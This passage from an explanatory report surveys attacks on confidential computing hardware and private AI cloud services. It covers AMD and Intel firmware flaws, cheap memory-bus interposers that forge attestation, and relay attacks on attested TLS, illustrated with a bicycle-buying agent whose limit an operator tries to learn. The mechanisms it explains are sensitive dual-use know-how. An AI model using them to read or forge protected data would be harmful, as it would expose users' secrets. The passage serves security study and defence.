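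In the other attack, they started an altered image and made the security processor report the original's measurement. This worked every time. This attack would be the worse of the two for the bicycle agent because it defeats the whole launch procedure. The operator could start an agent that tells sellers its limit. The owner would receive a report with a genuine signature and the measurement she expected, and send the 900 herself.

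The researchers told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025. In *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (April 2026), AMD says the flaw affects some products based on Zen 5, the latest of its processor designs in the tests. It also lists fixes for Zen 5 and the two previous generations, dated between 26 November and 15 December 2025. The bulletin gives minimum version values for attestation reports, so that an owner can refuse a machine whose firmware is too old.

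AMD rated the flaw 5.9 out of 10. The rating includes harm to the guest's integrity but none to its confidentiality, even though the researchers could read all of the guest's memory. The rating is also lower because the attacker needs administrative privileges, even though the product is supposed to keep the administrator out. Lowering the rating for this reason makes sense for most flaws, since an administrator of an ordinary server can already do almost anything.

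### Other ways in

Fabricked requires modified firmware, but BreakFAST, which Giersfeld and his co-authors reported to AMD in September 2025, requires only control of the hypervisor. The hypervisor isn't allowed to change certain settings inside the processor, but the security processor is, and it carries out some tasks at the hypervisor's request. The researchers turned such a request into a write to the processor's internal control network. They used this to switch off the check that keeps devices out of guests' memory, and could then forge attestation and turn on debugging, as Fabricked does.

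BreakFAST worked every time on Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors and took between 1 and 25 milliseconds. AMD (2026) rated the two underlying flaws 5.9 and 8.5. The higher rating reflects the possibility that an attacker could run code on the security processor itself, which would undermine everything that depends on that processor. The fixes came in the same firmware packages as those for Fabricked. AMD's bulletin at first listed version values that owners could look for in attestation reports, but AMD removed them in a revision of 24 September 2026. The bulletin therefore no longer tells owners how to confirm remotely that a machine has the fixes.

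Mior, also from ETH Zurich, is another attack on the server's setup of its table. This time the security processor's writes go to a device that the attacker controls. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers used a graphics card because they think the security processor reads the values back to check them. The card can return the expected values, so the check passes while part of the real table remains unprotected. The *Mior* (2026) web page is dated September, but the attack became widely known in November.

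The team tried Mior 1,000 times on a Zen 5 processor, the EPYC 9135, and it worked every time. It gave them the same access as Fabricked, even with ciphertext hiding turned on. They consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but had no suitable machines to test. Mior exploits a separate flaw, so the fix for Fabricked doesn't stop it. AMD lists a firmware fix for the security processor dated 12 August 2026, and planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware in December.

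*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in the processor cores themselves, not in the table. A core can run two threads at once, and the two share some of its circuits. If the guest is on one thread and the attacker on the other, the attacker can shift the guest's stack pointer, the register that marks where a program keeps its temporary data and the addresses it will return to. The program then continues with the wrong data or in the wrong place.

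The attacker never reads the guest's memory directly, but errors in a program's execution can reveal its secrets. Researchers at the German research centre CISPA recovered a private RSA key from a single faulty signature. They also got past the password checks of OpenSSH and sudo, two programs that control access to Linux machines, and ran their own code in the guest's kernel. CISPA lists every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected. AMD released microcode fixes in July and October 2025, according to The Hacker News (2026). An owner can also avoid the problem by setting the guest's policy to require that the two-thread feature be off, though this reduces speed somewhat.

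Another attack on the cores, Skyfall, became public in the same week as the press reports on Mior. When a guest fails to start, some of its data remains in the processor's cache, and *SKYFALL* describes how the hypervisor can recover it. The researchers obtained a disk encryption key this way, but they had altered the test guest to pause while the key was in its registers. They say a real attacker could reach that moment by stepping through the guest's instructions instead. AMD lists a microcode fix from August 2026 and planned further firmware for November.

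### Bugs to repair, or too much to trust

There's a fairly good case for treating the flaws behind these attacks as ordinary bugs. Each attack depends on a specific mistake, such as a lock that nobody checked, and AMD has fixed or is fixing the mistakes with firmware and microcode. The researchers demonstrated the attacks in laboratories. AMD has published the source code of the security processor's firmware for Zen 4, which helped the researchers find the flaws, and they want the company to publish more. On this view, new attacks are published regularly partly because people can inspect AMD's design. Intel's list of problems may be shorter partly because its design is closed to outsiders.

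The repairs haven't stopped the same kind of failure from recurring. *RMPocalypse* (2025) had already corrupted the ownership table during start-up, on three generations of processors, before Fabricked became public. BreakFAST and Mior followed. *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) added an attack in which the security processor no longer sees what is in the main cores' caches and so works with outdated data. AMD's February 2026 bulletin lists another flaw that let a hypervisor bypass the table, this one in the security processor's firmware, and rates it 5.9 (AMD, 2026).

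AMD and the researchers disagree about how serious Staleus is. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* says a practical attack depends on precise timing, while Schlüter and Shinde report a 100% success rate on the two processors they tested. These statements could both be true, because a hypervisor controls much of what happens on a server and may be able to arrange the timing reliably.

*Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, the ETH Zurich group's summary of its work, offers an explanation for the pattern. AMD designed the Infinity Fabric for computers whose firmware and hypervisor were trusted. In confidential computing, that software is considered hostile but still configures the network. The settings are spread over dozens of components that affect each other, and the group argues that nobody can test all the combinations or formally verify them at scale. It wants designers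 to fundamentally rethink these networks.

The researchers have an interest in presenting their attacks as a new class, but Mior supports their argument. AMD closed one route for diverting the security processor's writes during start-up, and within a year an attack used another. People from one university group worked on RMPocalypse, Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior. A large cloud provider or a government would have more staff and, in some cases, better documentation.

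So the second reading seems closer to the truth about the current design. Still, on a patched SEV-SNP machine, an honest-but-curious operator who looks for the 900 in memory finds ciphertext. Reading the limit takes a deliberate attack, possibly with modified firmware, which is harder to explain away as routine maintenance and probably involves more people. This gives useful protection against a nosy employee, but much weaker protection against a malicious provider willing to wait for the next flaw.

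Such a provider may not have to wait long, because it can hear about flaws before its customers do. Schlüter and his co-authors point out that cloud providers need early notice of a vulnerability so that they can install the fix, even though they are the potential attackers. AMD released the Fabricked fixes to its partners about four months or more before it published its bulletin. During that time, customers didn't know to check for a new firmware version. If a customer had sent a secret to an unpatched machine, the later fix could not make it secret again, and the customer could not tell from inside the guest whether anyone had read it.

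## Attacks on the memory bus by an operator with physical access

A patched confidential virtual machine keeps the bicycle agent's limit encrypted in memory and stops the hypervisor from changing it. The processor enforces both protections, but data travels between it and the separate memory chips along the memory bus, a set of fine wires on the motherboard. Someone who can open the server can put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot so the signals pass through it. A passive interposer only records the signals, while an active one also changes or suppresses some of them.

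### Reading a key without decrypting it

SEV-SNP and TDX encrypt memory deterministically, so under one key, the same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext (Wilke, *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures*, 2025). This let the operator tell the agent's refusals from its acceptances.

An observer can also build a dictionary. Suppose the agent signs its orders with a secret key that begins with the bits 0011 1010 0111. The signing routine processes the key four bits at a time. For each group, it copies one of 16 prepared numbers from a table to a working space at a fixed address. Suppose the agent also runs this routine, with the same table and working space, on an order reference that the seller chooses.

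A seller who owns the host picks a reference that contains all 16 groups, from 0000 to 1111, in order. The interposer records the ciphertext that goes to the working space each time. Three of the 16 entries might look like this, with the ciphertexts shortened to two digits:

| Group of bits | Ciphertext at the working space |
|---|---|
| 0011 | c4 |
| 0111 | 5e |
| 1010 | 91 |

Then the agent signs an order, and the seller sees c4, 91 and 5e. The seller looks them up in a dictionary of 16 entries and gets 0011 1010 0111, without ever learning the key that encrypts the memory. A 256-bit key has 64 of these four-bit groups, so the seller needs 64 lookups instead of a search through 2²⁵⁶ possible keys.

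In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues attacked real signing code in a similar way. The code fills a table and then fetches one entry for each group of secret bits. The researchers matched the ciphertexts of the fetched entries against a dictionary of the table. Making the code take the same path for every key doesn't prevent this, because the observer looks at the values, not the path.

Programmers can mix random numbers into sensitive data. Intel (2025) warns that doing so once only makes the attacker's dictionary of ciphertexts larger. Using new random numbers at every write protects better but takes extra memory.

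### A protection that didn't scale

Intel's first TEE, SGX, had stronger encryption when it came out for PCs in 2015. SGX protects a single program in a region called an enclave, rather than a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypted data using counters that changed with every write, so writing the same value twice produced different ciphertexts. The counters also provided freshness, the guarantee that data read from memory is the version last written, because an old ciphertext no longer matched the current counter.

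The processor could not hold all the counters, so most were in ordinary memory, where an attacker could have replaced them along with the data. A second level of counters therefore guarded the first, a third guarded the second, and so on up to a small set inside the processor.

*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) explains why Intel gave this up for servers. Developers had started to put whole applications into enclaves, which takes far more memory. Keeping more counters inside the processor extends the protected memory only in proportion. Each additional level multiplies the protected memory by eight, but it also takes up memory and gives the processor more to fetch. According to Chuang and colleagues, protected memory grew from 512 megabytes to one terabyte, a factor of 2,048. This would have taken four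 more levels, since three would multiply the memory by only 512.

Intel dropped the counters, leaving only the small delay that encryption adds. AMD and Arm also chose encryption without freshness. To keep software attackers out, Intel made its server processors return a fixed value when ordinary software tries to read protected memory. Firmware also checks at startup that no two protected addresses map to the same memory cell.

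According to the 2021 paper, the new server design no longer provides integrity or replay protection against an attacker with hardware. It keeps data confidential only from someone who sees the ciphertext once, not from someone who observes it while the data is changing. This is enough against a cold boot attack, which captures the memory at a single moment, but an interposer can capture ciphertext for as long as the server runs.

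### The attacks become cheap

*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) described a passive attack called Membuster. Addresses cross the bus unencrypted, even in the original SGX, so the researchers could follow which parts of its memory a program was using. According to Chuang and colleagues, earlier work put the cost of the equipment for such attacks at about $170,000, and companies that relied on TEEs often argued that physical attacks were too expensive to matter outside a laboratory.

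That argument failed within a year. The table covers four attacks on two generations of server memory, DDR4 and the newer DDR5. The cost figures come from the researchers, except for WireTap's, which comes from Keysight (2025).

| Attack | Made public | Memory | Type | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | DDR4 | Passive | About $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | DDR4 | Active | Under €50 |
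| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Passive | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | Active | $159 in parts |

In all four, the attacker also controls the server's system software, as an operator does anyway.

WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used a dictionary of ciphertexts to extract SGX attestation keys, which sign a machine's reports.

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, makes two addresses lead to the same memory cell, like the attack on Windows computers that misreport their memory size. Some of the same researchers had earlier done this to AMD servers with BadRAM, using about ten dollars' worth of equipment and one-time access to a memory module (summarised in De Meulemeester and Wilke (2025), *BadRAM*). AMD responded by checking for duplicate addresses at startup, as Intel does. The Battering RAM interposer behaves normally during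 that check and redirects addresses only later. The team could then read and change SGX memory at will and falsify the attestation of AMD virtual machines. KU Leuven says the attack leaves no trace.

TEE.fail extended WireTap's approach to DDR5. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts, with tweezers and simple soldering irons, and used it on a fifth-generation Intel Xeon and an AMD Zen 5 processor. The Intel machine had every current security update, and Intel's attestation service rated it "UpToDate". The researchers still extracted the key used to certify the machine's attestation keys, which let them sign any SGX or TDX report they liked. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says that the attack takes about 15 minutes and that one forged report passed at the highest trust level even though it contained nonsensical measurements.

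On the AMD machine, the team recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a common cryptography library, running in a confidential virtual machine. The processor's ciphertext hiding didn't prevent this, because the interposer reads the ciphertext from the bus.

### Writes that never arrive

TEE.fail's equipment could only observe the memory bus, and it had to slow the memory down, which made the attack easier to notice. DDRop, by De Meulemeester and colleagues, interferes with the memory while it runs at full speed. An attacker needs a few minutes with the server to install its circuit board and can do the rest in software. DDR5's new command format makes Battering RAM's redirection impractical, so DDRop instead causes the memory module to discard selected writes, and the processor gets no sign that they were lost.

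If the owner lowers the bicycle agent's limit from 1,200 euros to 900 and the interposer suppresses that write, the agent will still get 1,200 when it next reads its limit from memory. A hypervisor could achieve the same result by restoring the old ciphertext. AMD's ownership table is meant to stop that, but it can't stop the interposer from suppressing a write.

The researchers mainly targeted Intel's TDX, whose trusted code clears each new page table before using it. If that write never reaches memory, the table keeps the memory's old contents, and an attacker who has prepared those contents can give a virtual machine access to any part of the server's memory.

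The team demonstrated two attacks using this. In the first, they switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode and copied its memory in readable form. They couldn't choose the value they wrote, because the other machine's key turned it into random bits, so each attempt had a 50% chance of setting the debug flag. Afterwards they restored the original data, and the machine's attestation status didn't change. In the second, they replaced the launch measurement of their own virtual machine with that of a trusted program, so a machine with a back door could pass attestation as the trusted program.

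The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop's researchers call it the first interposer attack to break the integrity of a fully updated TDX system.

### One stolen key

An attestation key contains no customer's data, and an attacker can take it only from a machine within reach. The theft can still endanger customers of other machines, because owners of secrets use reports signed with such keys to decide which machines to trust with them.

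Suppose a dishonest operator buys one suitable server, extracts its key and starts the bicycle agent on a different computer with no protection. The operator uses the stolen key to sign a false report that the agent is running in a TDX machine with the latest updates. The owner accepts the report and sends her limit of 900. She may have insisted on a new processor with every patch, but the computer that receives her limit played no part in producing the report.

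A stolen attestation key doesn't let an attacker decrypt the memory of honest servers elsewhere, but it can still harm their customers if the servers share a secret. Secret Network, a blockchain service for private contracts, gives one master key to every computer that validates its transactions. The WireTap team received the master key for its test network by joining with a forged report. Chuang and colleagues obtained the master key by extracting one computer's private key from its enclave. They say this attack would work even if Intel secured its own attestation software perfectly. The master key exposes contracts even if they have only ever run on honestly operated machines.

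Graphics processors, which run most large AI models, have the same problem indirectly. Nvidia's confidential computing feature provides its own attestation for them. TEE.fail showed that an operator could pass off a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as its own without breaking into Nvidia's chip. Once the operator could forge the virtual machine's report, nothing reliable tied that virtual machine to the graphics processor in the Nvidia report. In the paper's demonstration, a language model application passed Nvidia's checks while running with no TEE protection. A user could therefore have checked both reports and still sent text to a service whose operator could read it.

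### Whether physical attacks count

AMD says in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel took the same view of WireTap and Battering RAM and decided not to list them in the public catalogue of security flaws. It repeated this position in its *TEE.fail* (2025). Intel's 2021 paper and the threat table AMD published with SEV-SNP, which both predate the attacks, support the companies' positions.

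Chuang and colleagues accept that the manufacturers said this, but see a gap between how the processors were designed and how they are used. The manufacturers assume that the operator keeps the server physically secure, but many customers choose these processors because they don't want to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks admit any computer that presents a valid report, wherever it is. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) responds to the manufacturers by calling physical access "exactly the threat model" that this hardware should address.

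Professional data centres are also vulnerable to technicians and contractors with access to the racks, people who handle the hardware in transit, and authorities that can compel access, according to De Meulemeester and colleagues. None of the research teams has reported finding an interposer in a commercial cloud, and a large provider would take a considerable risk by installing one.

The manufacturers have the stronger argument about what they promised. Intel described this weakness four years before anyone exploited it with a cheap interposer. But people also present confidential computing as protection from the cloud provider, which owns the motherboards. If physical attacks are out of scope, a customer who distrusts the provider still has to trust it not to touch the memory slots, which was easier to accept when the equipment for such attacks cost as much as a house.

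Companies that depend on the hardware were less alarmed by TEE.fail than the researchers were. Flashbots develops BuilderNet, which uses TDX to assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions without letting its operators exploit what they contain. The researchers had shown that an operator could trade ahead of BuilderNet's users undetected. Flashbots replied that its threat model already covered the attacks and that they had compromised no production system. This is consistent with the research, because the demonstration used a test installation. Secret Labs said that neither data nor funds on Secret Network were at risk. These assurances depend on who can join each network, because the attack works on the processors these services use.

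### Stronger encryption

Bringing back the counters would be the most direct repair, but it requires new processors. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel considers it impossible to change the encryption engine with an update. Counters also wouldn't hide addresses, so an attack like Membuster would still work. De Meulemeester and Wilke list the option of building the memory and processor into one unit, which limits the amount of memory and makes it hard to upgrade.

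Some recent Xeon processors have an intermediate option called cryptographic integrity. The processor stores a 28-bit checksum, made with a secret key, alongside every 64 bytes of memory. A random change to those bytes has about a 1 in 268 million chance of matching the checksum. Intel recommends this option against attacks like Battering RAM, and it also prevents DDRop from switching another customer's machine into debug mode.

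The checksum doesn't provide freshness. *SecScale* (2024) explains that an attacker can put back an old value together with its old checksum, and the processor will accept the pair. DDRop's forged launch measurement therefore works in this mode too. The checksum also doesn't stop a passive interposer like the one in TEE.fail, which doesn't change the memory. Intel's table of protections rates the mode as partial for confidentiality and integrity against physical attacks, and "No" for replay.

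### Knowing where the machine is

The other proposals leave the encryption unchanged and try to keep owners away from machines that an attacker can open. Owners currently can't tell where a server is. Daniel Genkin, who worked on both WireTap and TEE.fail, told a reporter that he had no way to check whether a server was in a reputable facility or "an attacker's basement" (Wombatech, 2025).

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) adds a second signature to attestation, from a Trusted Platform Module, a security component that the cloud provider certifies. The owner receives one statement that the processor is genuine and another that the machine belongs to, say, Google, with measurements that link the two. The researchers built this for TDX on Google Cloud. SEV-SNP doesn't yet record enough about a running machine for the same method to work.

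A simpler method is to keep a list of approved processors. Each processor has a unique number that appears in its attestation evidence. In *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), an organisation signs a certificate for the number of each processor it manages, and the owner compares this number with the one in the evidence. The comparison added about five milliseconds in tests, while the extra signature in the other method takes roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate immediately, without waiting for Intel or AMD.

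Such a list limits what an attacker can do with a stolen key. The manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from. An attacker who extracts a key from a server at home can still forge reports, but those reports carry that server's number, which isn't on any cloud provider's list. The owner of the bicycle agent would reject the forged report that fooled her before.

Manufacturers are moving toward identifying who owns or runs a machine. AMD lets registered cloud providers use a signing key that identifies the provider. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes signed statements that link an Intel machine to a named owner. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. Adding a processor requires a majority vote and evidence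 that takes effort to gather, such as a member's visit to the machine.

These checks share weaknesses. An organisation can guard its machines badly. Someone may also have extracted a server's key before the organisation bought it, in which case the processor would be on the list even though someone else has its key. Sakurai suggests that organisations reset the relevant data when they install a machine, where the hardware allows it.

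Above all, a list shows the owner whom she is trusting, but she still has to trust them. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a neutral third party that would lose more in reputation than it could gain by opening its own servers. This is reasonable if a small company runs the bicycle agent on machines it rents from a large cloud provider, because the company can't reach the memory slots and the provider probably has no stake in bicycle sales. But if the operator with ties to bicycle sellers owns the data centre, a valid certificate only confirms that the agent is running in that operator's building.

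## Private AI services whose code can be checked only in part

A phone can run a small language model, but a large one needs a data centre. Apple, Meta and Google each offer a service that sends a phone's request to such a model, and they promise that nobody except the user can read the request, not even their own staff. To make the promise believable, they let outsiders check some of the software.

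The servers still work on readable text. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security company's assessment of Apple's system, explains that homomorphic encryption didn't scale to large language models, so Apple needed access to unencrypted data.

### A request to Apple's servers

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024. Its servers, called nodes, use Apple's own processors and a stripped-down relative of the iPhone's operating system. Suppose the bicycle buyer's phone sends the instruction "Pay up to 900 euros for this bicycle". Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes roughly this route:

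1. The phone combines the prompt with the choice of model and its settings. It adds a single-use credential, which proves that the request is legitimate without identifying the user.
2. A load balancer, which distributes work among the nodes, suggests a few that are likely to be free. It knows which model the phone needs but not who is asking.
3. The phone checks the nodes' certificates and attestation, then encrypts the request so that only those nodes can read it.
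4. The request passes through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
5. A node decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

The load balancer and the other equipment around the nodes don't have the keys to decrypt the request.

### How Apple tries to keep its promises

Apple promises to keep no user data after it returns the answer. The program that runs the model deletes the request, and the node regularly replaces the memory areas it used, in case any data remains there. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, creates new disk encryption keys at every restart and never saves them, so the disk's old contents become unreadable. Between restarts, the promise depends on the software deleting every copy. Dunn and his co-authors found that ordinary systems easily miss copies in buffers and caches.

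Apple also promises that administrators can't look inside a running node. It left out remote login, debugging tools and a general logging system. Staff receive only measurements and log entries that Apple has defined and reviewed in advance. These limits also guard against accidents, such as an engineer copying user data while backing up a failing server.

Apple also wants to prevent an attacker from steering a chosen user's requests to a compromised node. The credential and the relay hide the user's identity from the load balancer, and only a few nodes can decrypt each request. Suppose an attacker controls one node in 1,000 and each phone encrypts its request to ten of them (both numbers are made up). If the selection is random, the attacker's node can decrypt 1% of requests. If someone sends 100 requests, the chance that it can decrypt at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The node may well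 be able to decrypt a frequent user's request eventually, but the attacker can't make this happen to a chosen user, and may not know whose limit of 900 euros it is unless the text identifies the person.

Apple's threat model, unlike AMD's and Intel's, includes attackers who can open a server. Apple takes high-resolution images of the components before it seals each server and activates a tamper switch. Several teams check the server again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors them. Phones send data only to servers that have the certificate resulting from this process.

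### A public list of permitted software

Apple records a hash, or short digest, of each software release in a transparency log, a public list that it can add to but can't secretly rewrite. Phones send data only to nodes whose attested software matches an entry. To run a version that spied on a few users, Apple would have to list it where researchers could see it.

Such logs often use a hash tree. The log's keeper hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. In a log with 1,024 entries, ten hashes are enough to prove that an entry belongs under the root. Deleting or changing an old entry would alter the root, so people who kept earlier roots could detect it. A dishonest keeper might still show different logs to different people, so some logs have independent witnesses.

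Researchers can't learn much from a hash without the software it came from. Apple therefore publishes the executable code of every production image, including the operating system and the Secure Enclave's firmware, but the source code of only selected parts. These parts include the phone program that enforces the attestation check, the filter for log entries, and tools for running a simulated node on a Mac, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. Apple also pays for reports of serious flaws.

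Researchers don't get the rest of the source code and must work out what it does from the executable files. They may also have to wait, because Apple allows itself up to 90 days after a log entry to publish the image. During that time, phones can trust software that no outsider has examined.

The hardware is harder to check. When a cloud company uses AMD's processors, a false attestation key would require a theft or AMD's help, because the operator and the manufacturer are separate companies. Apple both manufactures and operates its own nodes, so users still have to trust it about the chips that attest to its software, although the outside observer provides some assurance.

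### Meta, Google and the changes of 2026

Meta built Private Processing so that WhatsApp could offer features such as message summaries without giving Meta access to the messages. It uses AMD's SEV-SNP and Nvidia's protected graphics processors. Fastly runs the relay that hides users' addresses, and Cloudflare keeps the log. The table compares what outsiders can inspect, based on Apple's documents and the October 2026 version of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025).

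| | Apple | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes | Public log | Log kept by Cloudflare |
| Executable code | Public, for every production release | Available to eligible researchers |
| Source code | Selected security-critical parts | Some open-source components |
| Model weights and system prompts | Not covered by the promise to publish code | Private, though Meta logs their hashes |
| Test environment | Simulated node on a Mac | Close to the production system |

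Meta notes that Cloudflare's log is a list, not a hash tree. Cloudflare signs and numbers each entry, but outsiders depend more on Cloudflare to keep the list honestly than they would with a hash tree. WhatsApp users can also export a report of what their phone sent and which attested machines processed it.

Meta's protection doesn't cover web searches. If the model needs current information, it can send up to five queries of at most 100 characters each. They leave the protected machine in readable form and pass through Meta's ordinary systems to a search company. Meta doesn't link them to the user's identity, instructs the model to include as little as possible, and lets users see the queries or turn searching off. But even a query well under the limit, such as "city bike under 900 euros", can reveal what the user is looking for.

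In September 2026 Meta extended the system to its AI glasses, which need to remember earlier conversations. According to Help Net Security's *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (2026), Meta stores this information encrypted, and the user's device supplies the key to a verified machine when needed. The glasses use a log with public witnesses. Storing a history makes the service more useful, but it might also let an attacker who compromises a machine at the right moment get more than one request.

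Google has a similar service for its Pixel phones, with uses that include summarizing recordings (Google, *Private AI Compute*). The models run on Google's own AI processors, and Google describes a protected platform that runs only attested software, blocks administrators and encrypts data between machines. The security company NCC Group reviewed "selected aspects" of the system (*Public Report*, 2025). Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review, which covered the overall design and the AI processors but excluded the phone apps and the AMD-based platform. A review like this can find flaws, but it doesn't let other people repeat the checks on the next version.

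In mid-2026, Apple made its largest change when it began running some requests on Google Cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the Google machines use Intel processors with TDX, Nvidia graphics processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still decides which software its phones will accept. It records the machines' hardware in a public-style ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed, and it requires attestation from at least two independent manufacturers for the most sensitive components. Users depend less on Apple's own chips as a result, but they also rely on other companies' hardware that they can't inspect. Apple planned to phase in all the protections during a summer preview.

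### What a matching hash proves

If a modern hash function gives two files the same hash, they almost certainly contain the same bytes, because nobody knows a practical way to create a different file with that hash. A match found by a phone therefore shows that the attested software is the software in the log, provided that the hardware is genuine and uncompromised. It doesn't show whether that software is safe, or whether the machine has loaded anything that the hash doesn't cover.

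This second gap caused problems in WhatsApp's system. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a pre-launch audit that found 28 issues, eight of them serious. The system read a configuration file after the hardware had measured the software. A malicious employee could have added a setting to that file that made the machine load spying code, and the hash would still have matched.

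The measurement also left out tables that describe the computer's hardware to its operating system. A hostile hypervisor could have used them to add a fake device with access to protected memory. In a third case, phones relied on the version the firmware reported instead of checking AMD's signed certificate, so they could have accepted old firmware with known flaws as new.

Meta now restricts the settings, checks the hardware tables and takes the version from the certificate. Before the launch, it fixed 16 issues fully and four partly, and explained why it left the remaining eight, which were minor. A matching hash can also come from old software in which someone later found a flaw. Meta therefore gives log entries expiry dates and publishes a list of withdrawn versions every three hours.

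### The compiler that hid a back door

Publishing all the source code wouldn't prove that a service is private either. Computers run machine code, which a program called a compiler produces from the source. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson described a compiler that recognised the source of the Unix login program and inserted a back door that accepted a secret password. Reading the login program's source would not reveal the back door.

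Someone reading the compiler's source might find the trick, so Thompson added another. The compiler also detected when it was compiling a new version of itself, and inserted both tricks into the result. He could then delete them from the source, because the existing compiler would add them to any new version it compiled from the clean source.

David A. Wheeler's reply, which he published in 2005 and developed in a 2009 dissertation, uses a second compiler. Write *C*(*s*) for the file that compiler *C* produces from source *s*. The suspect compiler *A* is supposed to come from its own source, so that *A* = *A*(*s*). Wheeler takes an unrelated compiler *T* and computes

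*X* = *T*(*s*), then *Y* = *X*(*s*).

*X* and *A* contain different machine code because different compilers made them. But if both faithfully follow *s*, they should produce the same output from the same input, so *Y* should match *A* byte for byte. If *A* has a hidden trick that *T* doesn't share, *Y* will lack it and the files will differ. The method requires compilation to give the same result every time. It shows only that a compiler matches its source, so somebody still has to check the source for back doors written openly there.

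Because Apple publishes executable images, researchers could in principle find a back door that a dishonest compiler had added, which wouldn't appear in the source code. But machine code is much harder to read than source code, and outsiders can't rebuild the images because they have only part of the source. Trail of Bits reports that Meta has made progress toward letting researchers reproduce its images, but hasn't fully achieved it.

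Thompson warned that the same trick could sit in lower layers, down to a processor's microcode, where it would be even harder to detect. Those layers also have the least public code. Schlüter and his colleagues found the Fabricked flaw in AMD's processors with help from AMD's published firmware source. They wanted to test Intel's corresponding check too, but gave up because Intel doesn't document it. Intel's check may be sound, but the lack of a published attack is weak evidence of that if researchers can't test it. This matters more now that some of Apple's requests run on Intel's TDX. Apple says it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone there, and that its transparency promises extend to the firmware.

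### A verified connection to the wrong machine

Even if the software and hardware are sound, the user's encrypted connection must also end in the machine she verified. Many services combine attestation with TLS, the protocol that secures connections to websites. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and his collaborators have found two attacks on this combination.

The first is the diversion of a user's connection to another machine. A website's certificate identifies the server, while attestation identifies the software and hardware. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) found that when a protocol replaces the certificate with attestation, an attacker can redirect a connection to any machine that runs the same software in a TEE. One compromised machine anywhere could therefore endanger all the service's users.

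In a relay attack, the attestation report comes from one machine but the connection ends at another. Sardar (2026) outlines a simple version. The phone sends a random number and requires a signed report that includes it. An attacker who has intercepted the connection passes the number to a genuine machine, gets a new, valid report, and forwards it to the phone. The phone accepts the report and sends the 900-euro limit to the attacker.

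Putting the machine's public key in the report, as in the bicycle agent's launch, prevents this version of the attack. But the attack works again if the matching private key leaks from the genuine machine. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) analyses seven ways of tying a report to a connection, using a program that searches mathematical models of protocols for attacks, and finds that none of them prevents relaying.

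Much of the problem arises because these services send the report during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which both sides agree on encryption keys. The key that will protect the user's data depends on later messages in that exchange, so the report can't yet be tied to that key. The researchers propose sending the report after the handshake and including a value derived from a secret that only the two ends of the connection share. A relayed report would then contain the value for the attacker's connection to the genuine machine, so the phone would reject it.

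Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* lists the company's own product among those affected by the finding, along with Meta's Private Processing, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and a demonstration program from the Confidential Computing Consortium. The consortium's program went out of use in July 2026. On 4 September, Privasys, another affected company, switched to performing attestation after the handshake. That month, Sardar and colleagues judged that Contrast and Meta's service were still vulnerable.

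After the Trail of Bits audit, Meta had already added a random number from the phone to each report. This stops an attacker from reusing an old report, but not from relaying a new one. Meta's October white paper still describes a report that the machine sends during the handshake and ties to the phone's random number and the machine's public key. The machine creates a new key pair for every request, so an attacker would have to obtain the private key quickly.

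Researchers disagree about how hard it is to obtain such a key. Sakurai argues that it takes a physical attack, under the assumptions of his own design. Sardar and colleagues say that physical access isn't necessary, because software might leak the key or generate a predictable one. They point to a flaw in some AMD processors that could return poor random numbers while reporting success, though they don't claim that it exposed any particular service. An attacker who can already read a machine's entire memory gains little by relaying against users who connect to that machine, but relaying is more dangerous when only the key leaks.

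Other researchers have proposed repairs that need fewer changes. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which ties attestation to the current connection and checks the server's identity separately. It works with existing applications and certificates. Its developers tested it on a confidential virtual machine with a processor from the Chinese company Hygon. Sakurai's certificates for approved machines would also stop an attacker from diverting users to a machine outside the organisation.

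### Agents that share a protected machine

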